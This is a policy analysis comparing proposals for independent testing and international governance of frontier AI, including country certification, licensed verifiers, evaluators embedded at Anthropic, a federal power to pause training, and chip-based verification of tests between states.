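| Proposal | Who would have to agree | Who would lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certify countries and limit trade with the rest | Countries with large markets, and those that make advanced chips | Exporters in uncertified countries, and poor countries that can't afford a regulator |
| License independent verifiers | National or state legislatures | Developers that now choose their own testers, and small firms if the rules cover them |
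| Embed evaluators in companies | Each developer, unless a law requires it | Developers, which give up some control over what the public learns |
| Let CAISSI decide when to pause training | Congress, and the president unless Congress overrides a veto | American developers that are ready to train a new model, and their investors |
| Prove to other states that a test was genuine | At least the United States and China | Governments that gain by hiding or exaggerating what their models can do |
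| Seek common principles through the G20 | All the G20's members | Hardly anyone while the principles stay voluntary |

### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies or models. Each country would regulate the developers on its territory, and the organisation would check whether the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries what AI developers need, such as advanced chips.

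The plan closely resembles ICAO's audits, with trade limits in place of flight restrictions. No international body would have to review every release, and countries would have a reason to join even if their governments care little about safety. The plan covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier for military powers to accept but leaves out some of the most dangerous uses.

Chip controls would be easier to enforce than the import ban, because customs officers couldn't tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part. Penalties would be least credible against the United States and China, the countries that matter most. If either refused certification, members would have to give up trade with one of the world's two largest economies and possibly the best AI models.

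### Licensed verifiers

Private evaluators could do the testing under a public licence. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes such a verifier as an independent, expert-led body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Its finding would apply only to the version and use the verifier examined, so an updated model would need a new review. Lawmakers, rather than verifiers, would decide which risks call for a review.

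American states have begun to pass laws on independent evaluation of AI, though most don't yet require much. California created a licence for verifiers in September 2026 but doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department.

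Six months between assessments is long compared with the pace of model releases. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. A periodic assessment could check whether Google's procedures were sound, but most of those models would reach the public before the next assessment.

Developers might also choose the most lenient verifier. Kalkar and colleagues warn that companies already control much of the evaluation process, including who tests, who pays and what the public sees. The licensing agency could prevent developers from choosing their verifier by assigning one at random. That wouldn't stop a developer from writing documents for the auditor that differ from the ones its staff follow. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has already shown it will make one submission for California's AI safety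 law and another "for real".

### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, lists what remains off limits: customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

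- At the lowest level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report on these terms.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may criticise in public.
- At the highest level, where METR is, they have similar rights to publish and access like an employee's.

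Embedded staff can see a model during training and follow the discussions about its release. They could raise a problem before the launch plan is fixed, which an outside tester with a finished model can't do. They would also be well placed to judge whether a finding changed the company's decision, because they could compare that decision with the earlier plan.

METR has shown that closer access can produce findings of public interest. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei announced the training delay a few weeks after this estimate appeared, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, but he didn't attribute the delay to the estimate.

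The arrangement depends on Anthropic's consent, and the terms of publication were difficult to negotiate. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR had obtained better terms for an earlier project, where companies had no right to approve its industry-wide report, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

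The small team is another weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Those examiners also work for a public authority, so a bank can't remove them.

### A pause that CAISSI could order

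Amodei also wants a public authority to be able to stop training. According to Johnson, Amodei considered two ways of slowing AI down. One would limit the computing power companies may use for AI research. The other would block companies from training or deploying a model that reaches a set level of ability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second because a company can end its pause by making the model safer. He suggested Congress could let CAISSI decide when a pause is warranted.

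A ban on release alone would leave the developer free to use a dangerous model internally, including to build the next one. Amodei's plan would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, with an exemption for security and safety research.

House Democrats have called AI regulation a top priority for the majority they won in November. President Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, so supporters would probably need enough votes to override a veto. Some critics want the plan to go further. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

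CAISI would need to change a great deal before it could make good use of a power to pause training runs, since companies could challenge every order in court and its present budget would not cover many such cases. Developers that now hand over models with safeguards removed might also share less with an agency that could use the results to shut down a training run, so the agency would need a legal right of access to models as well.

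### Proving to another state that a test was genuine

If the United States told China that an American model had passed a safety test, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify three difficulties. The verifier has to know it is testing the right model, neither side can let the other see its secrets, and the test has to work.

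A trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a chip, could help with the first two. Both governments would approve the test program, and the sealed area would run nothing else. The developer would load its model in encrypted form, and the chip would compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and code. Only the agreed result and the fingerprint would leave the chip. If the model later sold to customers had the same fingerprint, the verifier would know it was the one tested.

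Current chips may not resist a government with the money and skill to break into them, especially if the chips are in its own building. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of the technique soon but thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They suggested physical inspections, interviews and protection for whistleblowers as partial substitutes.

Even a perfect chip couldn't rule out that a country had a second, undeclared model. Inspectors had the same problem in Iraq before 1991. Showing two rivals that they are nearly level can also be dangerous, so it would be safer to start by verifying safeguards than by comparing scores on cyberattacks.

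### Common principles through the G20

Britain's plan is less demanding. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain would act as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". He intends to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

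The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier developers. But it works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. The AI principles it endorsed in 2019 committed members to little. New principles would matter more if they specified a test method or a reporting duty that national regulators could copy into law, but the US government would also find them harder to accept.

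China might have trouble carrying out such a duty even if it agreed to it. Lee and Hedlin report that several agencies share AI supervision there and that some lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work in private institutes, which can't require a company to open its models.

### How a binding body could do harm

A regulator's approval can make customers careless about a model that is still dangerous. In the example above, a model whose failure rate was over the limit still passed 29% of the time. An advisory body makes the same mistakes, but fewer people rely on its verdict. It would help to publish the number of runs and everything the test left out, and to have approvals expire when the model changes.

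Mandatory testing can also protect large companies from competition. A $10 million review would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei's rules would let the leading companies shut others out, and that nobody would check the regulators who could stop a model. His first point is weaker for a law like Amodei's, which would cover only companies with models at or near the frontier, but such a law would still affect a small company trying to catch up. Court review and published reasons would answer part of his second point, though both slow the regulator down.

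A body that holds many companies' secrets is an attractive target for attackers. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Testing on the developer's own computers lowers this risk but gives the developer more control over the test.

### Wide membership or strong duties

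A powerful state may leave, or never join, a body that can constrain it. The result depends heavily on which states leave. Suppose the United States and China each account for 45% of the danger from frontier models, and eight other countries account for the remaining 10%. Suppose a strict agreement prevents 60% of the harm from countries that join, and a weak one prevents 5%.

| Agreement | Members | Harm prevented |
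| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | All ten | 5% |
| Strict | The eight smaller countries | 6% |
| Strict | The eight and either the United States or China | 33% |
| Strict | All ten | 60% |

With these invented numbers, strict duties without either power achieve about as much as weak duties for everyone, and one large member matters far more than the other eight together. Wide membership still has value the table leaves out, because countries that share test methods and incident reports may later accept stronger duties.

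The certification plan is meant to avoid the tradeoff by putting those who stay out at a disadvantage. Another way is to set a modest minimum for everyone and stricter rules for those willing to accept them. Amodei recommends this within the United States, where he wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and states to remain free to go further (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Internationally, the stricter group would have to include a market that developers don't want to lose, because otherwise developers could sell elsewhere. The EU is probably large enough, but its rules can't stop a company from training a model in another country.
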